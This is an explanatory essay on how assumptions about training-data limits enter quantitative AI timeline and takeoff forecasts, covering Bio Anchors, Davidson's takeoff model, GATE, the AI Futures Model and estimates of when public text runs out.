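# How assumptions about data limits enter AI timeline and takeoff forecasts

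## What timeline and takeoff forecasts calculate, and where data could enter

Most quantitative forecasts of advanced AI extrapolate the growth of compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. The same compute trend gives different dates depending on whether the forecaster assumes training data will keep up with it.

Training a large language model takes both computation and text. The model starts as a neural network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, hold no useful values. Developers have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over an enormous body of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Companies can get more computation by buying more chips, but the text has mostly come from what people happened to write and publish, and companies cannot increase that supply at will. In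 later stages of training, developers add other material, such as demonstrations by paid experts and reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are constructed tasks with automatic scoring in which a model learns by trial and error.

### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline forecast gives the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, usually as a spread of probabilities over years. The classic milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", which the research organisation Epoch AI explained in a 2022 guide, asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and in which year a developer could afford that much. Cotra estimated the required compute by comparison with the human brain and its evolution, and the affordable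 compute from trends in chip prices, algorithms and spending. The forecast date is the year in which the affordable amount catches up with the required amount.

Later forecasters have kept this structure but estimate the requirement differently. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for instance, estimates it by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, without reference to the brain.

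A takeoff forecast calculates the time between two milestones, so a figure such as "three years" means little unless the reader knows both milestones. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. He calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but notes that 5% might reflect a single success such as automated driving, and that by 50% the economy might already have changed beyond recognition. The AI Futures Project measures from the full automation of coding inside an AI company to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

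A data shortage can lengthen the timeline without lengthening the takeoff, or the reverse. If developers lack the data to make AI good at research until 2035, for example, but AI improves quickly after that, the timeline is longer and the takeoff is not. If AI masters research early but then has to learn thousands of other occupations for which nobody has collected data, automated research arrives on schedule but the takeoff, as Davidson defines it, takes longer.

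### A date as a distance divided by a speed

Compute-centric models, the family to which most of these forecasts belong, rest on one equation:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the algorithms

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a better algorithm reaches the same capability with half the arithmetic, effective compute doubles with no added hardware. The models rest on the assumption that effective compute determines what AI can do. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

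Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, include a worked example. Over the preceding decade, the compute in the largest training runs had grown by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms had contributed about 0.4, for a total of 1. He guessed that the total would rise to 1.3 a year during takeoff, since AI would by then be speeding up research, and that the distance from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do 100% was about 3.5 orders of magnitude. Dividing 3.5 by 1.3 gives a little under three years. His aggressive case, with a distance of 1 and a speed of 2, gives half a year, and his conservative case, with a distance of 8 and a speed of 0.5, gives sixteen years. He labelled all of it "very tentative".

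The same division gives a timeline. Suppose, for illustration, that a milestone lies five orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond today's largest run. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of current growth rates, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. For software, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, or 1 order of magnitude, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Together these rates add 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, which puts the milestone about three years off. It is five years off if software progress is at the bottom of that interval, and about two if it is at the top.

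Real models let the speed change, because AI that automates part of the research speeds up the rest. For a gap of four orders of magnitude, Davidson estimated eight years by simple division and five years with his full simulation, which includes this feedback.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, built a simplified timeline model and named two key uncertainties in it, how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks. Data affects both. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress a year covers everything that lowers the compute needed for a given capability, including better training data as well as better algorithms. A forecaster whose equations have no term for data may therefore still be extrapolating improvements in data as part of algorithmic progress, and assuming that they continue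 at the old rate.

### Why larger runs have needed more data

Forecasters trust extrapolation because of scaling laws, which researchers find by training many models of different sizes. As the model, its training data and the compute grow, the error in predicting text (the "loss") falls along a smooth curve, so researchers can use small runs to predict the results of large ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported such curves across several orders of magnitude. When model size is the limiting factor, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%.

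Kaplan and colleagues found that this regularity depends on growing the model and the dataset together, because returns diminish if either stays fixed while the other grows. They thought this condition would be easy to meet because they estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and would need only 1.8 times as many tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) revised that estimate in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They attributed the difference from the earlier estimate partly to that team's use of one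 fixed training length for every model. To test their rule, they trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as an existing one, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

One of their fitted formulas shows why data cannot simply stand still:

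L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens; A, B, α and β are positive constants fitted to the experiments. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because language is not fully predictable. The term with N is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the term with D is the penalty for too little training text. If D is fixed, making the model larger drives the term with N towards zero, but the loss never falls below E + B/D^β, so past some point extra compute barely reduces it.

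The amount of data a training run needs isn't fixed. According to the survey of results in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other researchers have reproduced the roughly equal scaling, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the data is of higher quality. Developers have also trained on far more tokens than the Chinchilla ratio prescribes, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run, which matters to a company with many users. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) notes that some models, particularly the Llama 3 family, were trained on about ten times more.

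The classical laws also do not account for repeated data. Hoffmann and colleagues used a body of text larger than any of their runs consumed, so every token was fresh. If a model instead makes several passes over U unique tokens, the total D is U times the number of passes. As *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, the classical laws do not distinguish a trillion fresh tokens from a hundred billion tokens read ten times. Forecasters need other evidence to predict what happens when fresh text runs out.

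### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can refer to several different shortages, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Davidson distinguished three in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

A developer is short of quantity when it would benefit from more data like the data it already has. For example, it may have used all of Wikipedia and have a use for another Wikipedia of the same standard. A developer is short of quality when it needs better examples of skills that the data already contains. A model may have seen many solutions to hard mathematics problems and still need careful step-by-step solutions written by experts. A developer is short of coverage when the data contains no examples of a skill. Davidson's example is a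 collection that contains finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one.

Each of these shortages roughly corresponds to a different part of the equation. Too little data limits how large a training run is worth paying for, and so limits training compute. Poor quality mostly lowers the efficiency factor, because a model that learns from better examples reaches the same capability with less compute. Missing coverage weakens the last link, from effective compute to tasks. A model could have all the effective compute that a forecast requires and still fail at factory work because its training data included no examples of it. A single change can also affect more than one shortage. A developer who filters out poor web pages raises the quality of the data but reduces its quantity, and whether that eases a shortage or creates one depends on which of the two was limiting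 progress.

### Four ways to treat data

The simplest treatment is to leave data out, as Davidson did in 2023. His framework has software and compute as inputs but not "data/environments", an omission he listed among its limitations. Leaving data out in effect assumes that data will keep improving roughly as it did in the years from which the trends come, rather than that data is unimportant. The AI Futures Project states its own version of this assumption, saying that its model implicitly takes progress in data to be proportional to progress in algorithms, and acknowledges that data could in practice be more or less of a bottleneck than that.

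A forecaster can instead cap the size of training runs. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that, if trends continued, training sets would be about as large as the entire stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The forecaster converts such a stock into the largest run it can usefully supply, and stops counting growth in compute beyond that size. In the illustration above, the speed would then drop from 1.7 orders of magnitude a year to the 1.0 that comes from software. The cap need not be permanent. Villalobos and colleagues listed synthetic data (training data that AI models produce), learning from other domains where data is plentiful, and more efficient use of data as ways progress might continue.

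Other forecasters leave data out of the model and adjust its output afterwards. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and data bottlenecks that it does not represent. He did not say how much of the shift was due to data. Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed Davidson's 2023 report, argued for longer timelines for several reasons, including concerns about dataset quality. Forecasters can also adjust a probability instead of a date. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by some year if there is enough data, but sees a 20% chance that data will fall short and the milestone will be missed as a result. The forecaster should then report 40%. Such adjustments are easy to make but hard to check, because their size comes from judgement rather than an equation.

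The remaining treatment makes data an input to AI research itself. It bears mainly on takeoff, especially a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster with little growth in hardware. There, the amount of text on the web matters less than whether the AI systems doing the research can learn what they need to keep making discoveries. Today's models know the standard techniques of machine learning from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and pieces of code. If AI invents a new technique, no such body of writing exists for it, and the next model may understand it less well than it understands the old ones. In this treatment, a data shortage changes how quickly each round of AI research leads to the next, so a forecaster has to include it in the feedback loop, and its effect on the date depends on the rest of the loop.

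## Forecasts that leave data out, and their reasons

Four of the best-known compute-centric forecasts have no variable for training data, and all of the forecasters acknowledged the omission. The first was Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report in 2020. Tom Davidson adapted its estimates of the compute that advanced AI requires and built his Full Takeoff Model on them in 2023. Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model. Some of its researchers then built another model, described in *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), that combines the same kind of AI forecast with a model of the world economy. The AI Futures Project published its model later in 2025.

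### Bio Anchors: data as a cost of computing

Cotra's draft gave transformative AI a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Holden Karnofsky explained her method to lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* in 2021, when he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, which had published the draft. In her method, the compute that a transformative model would need depends on the size of the neural network and the kind of task it has to learn. Cotra assumed a network ten times the size of the human brain, in case artificial networks use their size less efficiently than brains do.

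The kind of task matters because a network learns by trial and error, and it has to attempt a task, or watch someone do it, a very large number of times. In outline:

training compute = compute to run the model for one second × seconds per try × number of tries

Data enters the estimate through the last two factors. A million tries at something a person does in a second, such as telling a cat from a dog, take a million seconds of running the model. A month of continuous thought is about 2.6 million seconds, so a million tries at a month-long task take about 2.6 million times as long. Karnofsky estimated that, at 2021 prices, training a brain-sized model on tasks that take days, weeks or months of thought would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected budgets for a single training run to reach $1 trillion or more, which would close part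 of that gap.

Cotra's technical reviewers found the treatment of task type the most contentious part of the report. Some thought it far too pessimistic because many long tasks break down into short ones. A model that has had a million tries at adding the next sentence to a half-finished essay may be able to write a whole essay by repeating that step, without practising on whole essays. If research breaks down in the same way, the second factor shrinks from months to seconds and the forecast date moves much earlier.

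The formula counts the computation needed to process each try but not the work of obtaining one. That is reasonable for text prediction, since every word on the web is a ready-made try at guessing the next one. But somebody has to set up each month-long research project, and a person or a program has to judge the result. If people had to supply a million of these projects by doing the work themselves, it would take about 83,000 years of labour, which the formula would leave out.

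Cotra wrote that a precise forecast would lower her probabilities somewhat in case datasets and environments were not ready by the time the compute was, but she did not say by how much. She also reserved about 10% of her probability for the case in which no amount of compute would be enough with the ideas of 2020. In the online debate that followed, one defender of the report read roughly half of this reserve as an allowance for a severe data bottleneck and invited anyone who found 5% too low to change it to 25%. That change would raise the reserve from 10% to 30% and multiply every other probability by seven ninths. The chance of transformative AI by 2055 would fall from 50% to about 39%, and the chance by 2100 from 80% to about 62%. This is a severe version of the worry because it assumes developers never overcome the shortage.

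Karnofsky conceded that Bio Anchors could be too aggressive because it assumes that compute is the bottleneck. He wrote that developers also have to find a way for the AI to get a huge number of tries at the key task, which might prove "prohibitively difficult". He still thought the report was more likely to be too conservative, partly because developers might find a far more efficient method than brute trial and error.

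Karnofsky went further in a second essay from the same year, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that the method proceeds as if compute were the only major obstacle, which it probably isn't, and that transformative AI could take a very long time if data and environments for some crucial tasks are extremely hard to get. He used Bio Anchors to estimate when compute would stop holding developers back. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford almost any training run that anyone has thought necessary by 2060, and they would have had forty years to work on everything else. He put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. He gave at least 10% for 2036 but had little sympathy for estimates above 50%, partly because fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right training data and environments. Data was therefore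 a reason for him to doubt near-term forecasts, but it mattered less over longer horizons.

### The Full Takeoff Model: two conditions, both about compute

In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Davidson measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could readily automate 100%. He weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and an organisation that made them a priority could finish them within a year.

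In Davidson's model, AI takes over a task once someone has carried out a training run large enough for AI to perform it and there is enough compute to run as many AI workers as it takes to replace the people doing it. The model doesn't require examples of the task to train on. Davidson could have represented a data shortage by assigning a very high training requirement to work that nobody has recorded, but he did not set requirements task by task. Instead, he set the gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% of tasks, and the model derives the rest of the curve from that number using two rules. Each further order of magnitude unlocks more tasks than the last, and the gap between 1% and 20% is half as wide as the gap between 20% and 100%.

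Davidson's best guess was that the lower gap is at least as wide as the upper one, but he didn't use it because it conflicted with estimates of AI revenue. If AI needs 10^30 FLOP to do every task and both gaps are four orders of magnitude, 1% of tasks would be within reach at about 10^22 FLOP, and developers had already done runs of 3 × 10^24. Yet 1% of the world's wage bill is around $500 billion a year, and estimates of AI revenue at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion. Davidson took this conflict as a reason to think the gaps are narrower. A shortage of suitable data would also explain why such large models earned so little, but his model can't represent that explanation.

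The feedback from automation to research drives most of the results. In software, for example, Davidson guessed that human spending on research would grow by about 25% a year during a period of intense interest in AI. AI's contribution grows at a rate equal to the share of research tasks it does multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute doubles each year (100% growth), AI's contribution matches the human one when AI does a quarter of the tasks, and exceeds it beyond that point. Davidson thought the true threshold was somewhat higher, because tasks that AI cannot yet do would hold back the rest.

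In Davidson's medium scenario, the takeoff lasts 5.0 years, or 14.0 with the feedback switched off. In the scenario with the shortest timeline it lasts 3.7 years with the feedback and 16.5 without, and in the one with the longest, 15.7 and 63.6. An aggressive version of the medium scenario takes under half a year, and a conservative one takes 27 years. These durations depend heavily on AI research speeding up software progress. Davidson took the starting rate of that progress from history, so any part of it that came from better data accelerates along with the rest in his model.

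*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* lists four limitations, the first of which is "Ignores data/environment". The other three concern the lag before companies deploy new AI, the smoothness of progress, and the equation of capability with effective compute. Davidson does not say which way any of the four would move the result.

Varying a model's parameters doesn't account for an input the model leaves out. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, an online version of Davidson's model, summarises 10,000 runs with different parameter values and tests which parameters matter most. The spread among those runs reflects uncertainty about compute requirements, research returns and spending. No run could include a year in which developers had enough chips but too little training data, because the model has no parameter for a data shortage.

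### GATE: limits on everything except data

Erdil and colleagues wanted a model that economists could use, so they put the AI forecast inside a simulated world economy. A planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, and research on hardware and software. The spending on AI hardware and research produces effective compute. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute for running models determines how many digital workers can do them. Automation then raises output, and the planner reinvests part of the gain.

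Users choose the parameters, most importantly the effective compute that full automation requires and the gap over which automation spreads, and the program plots the resulting path over several decades without giving a headline date. By default, it starts from world output of $110 trillion and hardware that does 10^18 FLOP per dollar per year.

Several things can limit growth in this economy. Hardware efficiency is capped, by default at 100,000 times today's level. Software efficiency is also capped, at 10,000 times the 2025 level according to the parameter table but 100,000 times according to the accompanying explanation. Building chips in a hurry wastes money. Energy and the heat from computers are also constraints. Data has no price in the model and no stock that could run out.

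Erdil and colleagues explain leaving data out more fully than Davidson did. They list "Failure to incorporate data production" among the model's limitations and say the model could predict automation too early, because data may be scarce or poor where compute is abundant. They expect the problem to be worst for work that involves a body or physical experiments, where data costs the most to gather. Their plans for future work include a version with explicit data requirements for the stage before AI reaches human-level performance, which suggests that they expect data to matter much less afterwards.

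The GATE paper suggests adding data as a complement to compute, meaning that plenty of one does not make up for a lack of the other. The model already treats tasks as complements, and the paper's example of this gives an idea of what missing data could do. In the example, workers are spread evenly over all tasks, the substitution parameter is −0.5, and a third of the tasks then get unlimited labour. Output rises to only 2.25 times its original level, because the other two thirds hold it back. At the default setting of −0.65, the same calculation gives about 1.9 times. GATE could therefore already calculate how small the gain would be if AI had suitable training data for only a third of the economy's tasks. But nothing in the model would make AI stop at a third, since enough compute always unlocks the next task.

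An optional feature comes closer to representing a data limit by letting the planner be unsure whether compute will lead to full automation. It gives weight to curves that match the true one up to a point and then level off below 100%. Such a curve is a fair picture of an economy in which some work never yields enough data. But the true curve always reaches full automation, so a plateau never occurs in the simulation, though the possibility of one can make the planner invest more cautiously.

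As in Davidson's model, the rate of software progress may include some of the influence of data, though how much depends on which estimate one uses. Erdil and colleagues review three estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given result to halve. Two are based on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and give 16 months and 9 months. The third is based on language models and gives about 8 months. ImageNet researchers used the same photographs year after year, so progress there came mostly from better methods. Developers of language models changed their training text along with their algorithms, so an estimate based on their results can include gains from both.

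Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours reviewing the paper, thought its biggest flaws lay elsewhere. He objected that its assumptions were in effect equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance, according to Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. Even the website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median takeoff. He did not include data in his written list of weaknesses. A reader who expects AI to become much better than people at research may consider the omission of data minor compared with assumptions that make the forecast date later.

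### The AI Futures Model and the extrapolation of task length

The AI Futures Project bases its extrapolation of coding tasks on measurements by METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This length, called the system's time horizon, has grown roughly exponentially. The forecasters extend the curve to the point at which they expect AI to do all the coding in an AI company, then simulate how automated research leads to superintelligence. Under Eli Lifland's assumptions, the model's median was late 2030.

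The AI Futures Project's model has no separate variable for data. It treats progress in data as implicitly proportional to progress in algorithms, so data is included in the software rate. This assumption is mild before AI takes over much of the research, because data and algorithms have improved together for years and the model continues that trend. It is a strong assumption during a takeoff, because when AI researchers make algorithmic progress five times faster, the model in effect makes data improve five times faster as well. A thousand AI programmers can test new training algorithms around the clock, but they can't speed up a year-long engineering project that has to finish before it can be recorded as training data. The proportion would still hold if AI systems generated most of their own training data, and data might even improve faster than algorithms in that case, which is why the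 project allows for error in both directions.

A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons directly, without modeling compute, makes the same assumption. The curve records what AI systems achieved with all the inputs developers gave them, including a growing supply of code, expert demonstrations and RL environments. It therefore already reflects whatever data contributed in the past, which is an advantage over a forecast built from compute alone. But extending the curve assumes that this contribution continues. Suppose horizons double every six months and better data accounts for a third of that growth. If data then stopped improving, the doubling time would rise to nine months, and a milestone six doublings away would take four and a half years to reach instead of three.

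Keeping the contribution constant may also get harder as tasks get longer. If horizons double every six months, frontier tasks become four times longer each year. If developers need people to demonstrate those tasks for models, the price of each example also quadruples each year. Developers avoid this increase if models that have mastered day-long tasks can string them together into month-long ones. Cotra's reviewers disagreed about whether models can do this. A trend line cannot settle the question in advance, because it looks the same until models reach tasks too long for this to work.

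Leaving data out is less risky in a forecast of automated coding than in a forecast of superintelligence. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, and a computer can check much of it by running tests, so data may limit AI less in software than in almost any other kind of work. A superintelligence would also have to master kinds of work that nobody writes down.

### Why forecasters expected money to solve the problem

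The main argument for leaving data out is that developers can buy it. One defender of Bio Anchors calculated that a company spending $10 billion on compute for one training run could afford to spend another $1 billion on data, enough to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year each for five years to build training environments and to collect and check examples. The same defender added that large technology companies already have products and staff that gather data on a huge scale. Others expected developers to concentrate on compute while it is the scarce input, then turn to data once they have plenty of compute.

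Whether a billion dollars is enough depends on the length of the tasks. The 2,000 professionals supply 10,000 years of work. If a model needs a million examples and a person has to do the task to produce each one, day-long tasks take about 4,000 years of work and cost $400 million, well within the budget. Month-long tasks cost about $8 billion, nearly as much as the compute, and year-long tasks cost $100 billion. Nobody knows whether a million is the right number, and a model can make many attempts in an environment that scores itself, which would greatly reduce these figures. Even so, the argument that money can buy the data is much stronger for short tasks than for long ones, and Cotra's high-end estimates concern long ones.

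A researcher who had worked on benchmarks for language models raised a different objection in the same debate. People have paid for translated texts and captioned videos, he argued, but those cases get noticed because they were the easy ones. For a task on the scale of automating science, developers may not know what the right dataset would look like, and they can't commission something they don't know how to specify. He doubted, for example, that GPT-3 was learning physics from the textbooks in its training data, even though working out the answers printed at the back would have helped it to predict them. Later models learned to solve such exercises and far harder ones, which counts against his pessimism about subjects with checkable answers. However, developers achieved this partly by adding worked solutions and automatically scored problems, the kind of purchase the other side had predicted.

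As a fallback, the defender argued that most transformative tasks may need data that is hard to get, but developers need only one that doesn't. Another participant, who broadly accepted Cotra's numbers, was unconvinced. He replied that if there were five or more separate tasks whose automation would each transform the world, it would be strange for transformative events to have been so rare. He called the data problem one of the most compelling objections to Bio Anchors, and thought the report would have been much stronger with more to say about it. He still kept to its dates because the internet already holds so much information, companies can record their own researchers at work, and science and engineering, which might be transformative enough on their own, leave a good digital record.

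Some forecasters were reassured by how little data people need. A person can become a competent scientist after a couple of decades of ordinary life and schooling, having read far less text than a language model does. They reasoned that general intelligence therefore doesn't require a vast dataset, and that AI that matched human sample efficiency (how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill) would avoid the data shortage. The benchmark researcher answered that an infant's brain is already the product of long evolution, while Bio Anchors starts from a network with random parameters. A forecaster who estimates compute by assuming that a crude network learns by brute repetition can't also assume that it learns as efficiently as a child. The two assumptions could apply to different stages, though. Developers might train a network extensively until it can learn new things the way people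 do, and only that first stage would need a great deal of data. No one has projected a date for this, so it is better support for the view that data won't block progress forever than for any particular year.

The remaining reason is practical. Forecasters can count compute, put a price on it and project it from decades-old trends, but nobody has a unit for measuring "the right data for automating science". Compute has also been a useful predictor in the past. Erdil and colleagues cite a 1976 estimate by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec that the part of the human brain that handles vision had about 1.6 million times the computing power of the machine vision systems of the day. Closing that gap takes about 21 doublings, or roughly forty years at the pace of Moore's law, and computer vision did become impressive by about 2016. They also quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who concluded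 from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end.

Moravec's success is weaker support for leaving data out than it seems. The vision systems that confirmed his forecast learned from ImageNet and similar collections, which people had spent years assembling and labelling. The compute arrived on schedule and the data was ready too, so a forecast that mentioned only compute still came true. His example shows that compute can be a good guide to timing when someone collects the data, but labelled photographs are cheap compared with the data developers now need.

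The argument that funding will solve the data problem also depends on having enough time. Karnofsky could set the problem aside because Cotra's median was more than thirty years away and he was willing to bet on four decades of well-funded effort. A forecaster whose median for automated coding is around 2030 is betting on only a few years of effort. That bet may well be sound for coding, because budgets have grown greatly since 2020 and software needs less new data than most work. But in a fast takeoff, later milestones follow within a year or two, and developers would have to gather data on the rest of the economy's work in that time.

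## Forecasts that treat data as a cap on training runs

A forecaster can count the data that already exists and cap training runs at the size that data can support, rather than assume developers will buy whatever data they need. The forecaster then compares this cap with the largest run that electricity supply, chip production and communication delays between chips would allow. The lowest of these limits becomes the forecast's ceiling on training compute.

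### Counting the usable text

In the first version of their paper, in 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to have used all the high-quality text by 2024. They counted only about 10 trillion tokens of it, because they assumed that good training data is a roughly even mix of web pages and scarce curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Their 2024 revision moved the median date to 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. They had raised their estimate of the usable text because of two findings by other researchers. Carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections do, which raised the estimate fivefold, and models can learn from several passes over the same text, which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

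For the revision, Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty in each factor, has a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. As a check, they estimated how much text internet users upload each year and added up the years. The total, 3,100 trillion tokens, includes private messages and other text that search engines cannot reach, so they treated it as an upper bound.

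Much of this text is not worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use between 10% and 40% of the web's deduplicated text without losing much performance. In one experiment they cite, the best model was trained on only a tenth of the original crawl, and adding back the rest brought no benefit.

Training on the same text more than once increases the effective stock. Researchers who tested this estimated that repetition is worth, at most, 3 to 15 times as much fresh text. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top of that range to 5, because a 15-fold gain would take far more passes than the one to four that developers usually make. The two adjustments largely cancel out. For example, a fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion, and a threefold gain from repetition brings that back to about 300 trillion, which is their published estimate of the effective stock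 (90% interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

Comparing training datasets with the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens understates how much of the available text developers already use, because the effective stock includes credit for repetition. Microsoft AI (2026) pre-trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-made text and tried to remove anything that AI had written. That is 10% of the effective stock, but 15% to 60% of the distinct web text left after quality filtering, which is about 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

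### From tokens to compute, and from compute to a date

If C is training compute, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and r the number of tokens per parameter, then N = D/r, and the usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D = 6 × D² / r

Following Hoffmann and colleagues, Villalobos and colleagues set r to 20, which gives C ≈ 0.3 × D². They expected the effective stock to be about 400 trillion tokens when developers exhaust it. For that stock, the formula gives 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP, which rounds to the 5 × 10^28 they reported.

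The compute a training run can use grows with the square of the available data because a developer with more text also trains a larger model. With ten times the text, a developer can train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times as many tokens, which takes a hundred times the compute. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

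To find the exhaustion date, Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of training sets in two ways and weighted the projections equally. One extends the historical trend of growth by about 2.4 times a year. The other starts from a forecast of compute and uses the formula in reverse to find how much data each run would need. The projections agree until around 2030, when limits on money and hardware slow the one based on compute. A rough calculation gives the same median. The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and at 2.4 times a year they would grow fortyfold, to 400 trillion, in a little over four years.

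An estimate of the stock of text that is wrong by a factor of ten therefore moves the exhaustion date by only about two and a half years, but it changes the largest possible training run by a factor of a hundred. A forecaster can be fairly confident about when the text will run out and still know very little about how large a run it will support.

How developers use the text matters too. If they keep models small by training on five times as many tokens per parameter, the cap falls to about 6 × 10^27 FLOP and they reach it a year earlier. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with a hundred times as many, developers would have exhausted the stock by 2025. Developers can also keep enlarging the model after the text has run out. Using the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues with the data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that this could deliver gains worth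 up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before levelling off. A forecaster who stops counting compute at the cap omits those gains.

Villalobos and colleagues also considered ways to get past the cap. Private text would raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens and delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. They doubted that developers would use much of it, because using it would violate users' privacy, much of it is low quality, and it is split among competing companies. Paying people to write more would not help much. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. They had more hope for remedies such as synthetic data, and expected growing investment to make some of them work. They cited Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2023 estimated a 10% chance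 that a lack of data would halt scaling.

### Comparing data with power, chips and latency

A cap of 5 × 10^28 FLOP matters only if developers would otherwise exceed it. In 2024, Epoch AI looked at whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six more years of growth would take them to about 2 × 10^29. Epoch AI estimated four limits on this growth separately.

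| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | How fast US data centres can add capacity, and how much of it one company can get |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | Output of advanced packaging and fast memory |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Stock of text, images and video, and how much of it is useful |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Time a large model needs to process each batch of data |

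In the power estimate, US data-centre capacity grows from about 40 to 90 gigawatts. Other uses take 60, which leaves 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company has a third of that and puts 80% of its share into one run, that run gets about 8 gigawatts, more than the roughly 6 the trend requires. For chips, the central estimate was 100 million units equivalent to Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The latency limit exists because a model has to finish one batch of data before it starts the next. Larger models take longer to process each batch, and beyond a certain batch size, adding more data to each batch does little to improve learning.

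Epoch AI concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, and that power was likely to run short first, followed by chips. Data had the widest range by far, at 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens in the study's summary and 450 trillion to 23,000 trillion in the main text. The formula reproduces the study's compute range from the main text's figures. The low end is 0.3 × (4.5 × 10^14)², or 6 × 10^28 FLOP, and the high end is 0.3 × (2.3 × 10^16)², or 1.6 × 10^32, which rounds to 2 × 10^32. Because the formula squares the number of tokens, a fiftyfold uncertainty about tokens becomes a roughly three-thousandfold uncertainty about compute.

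Text alone would not have supported the trend. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, some thirty times the largest known training set. Training a model with thirty times the parameters on thirty times the data would take 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, which fourfold annual growth would reach in about five years. For larger runs, Epoch AI relied on images and video. It estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and guessed that each image or second of video is worth about 22 tokens of text, within a range of 2 to 290. Together they would add roughly 400 trillion tokens.

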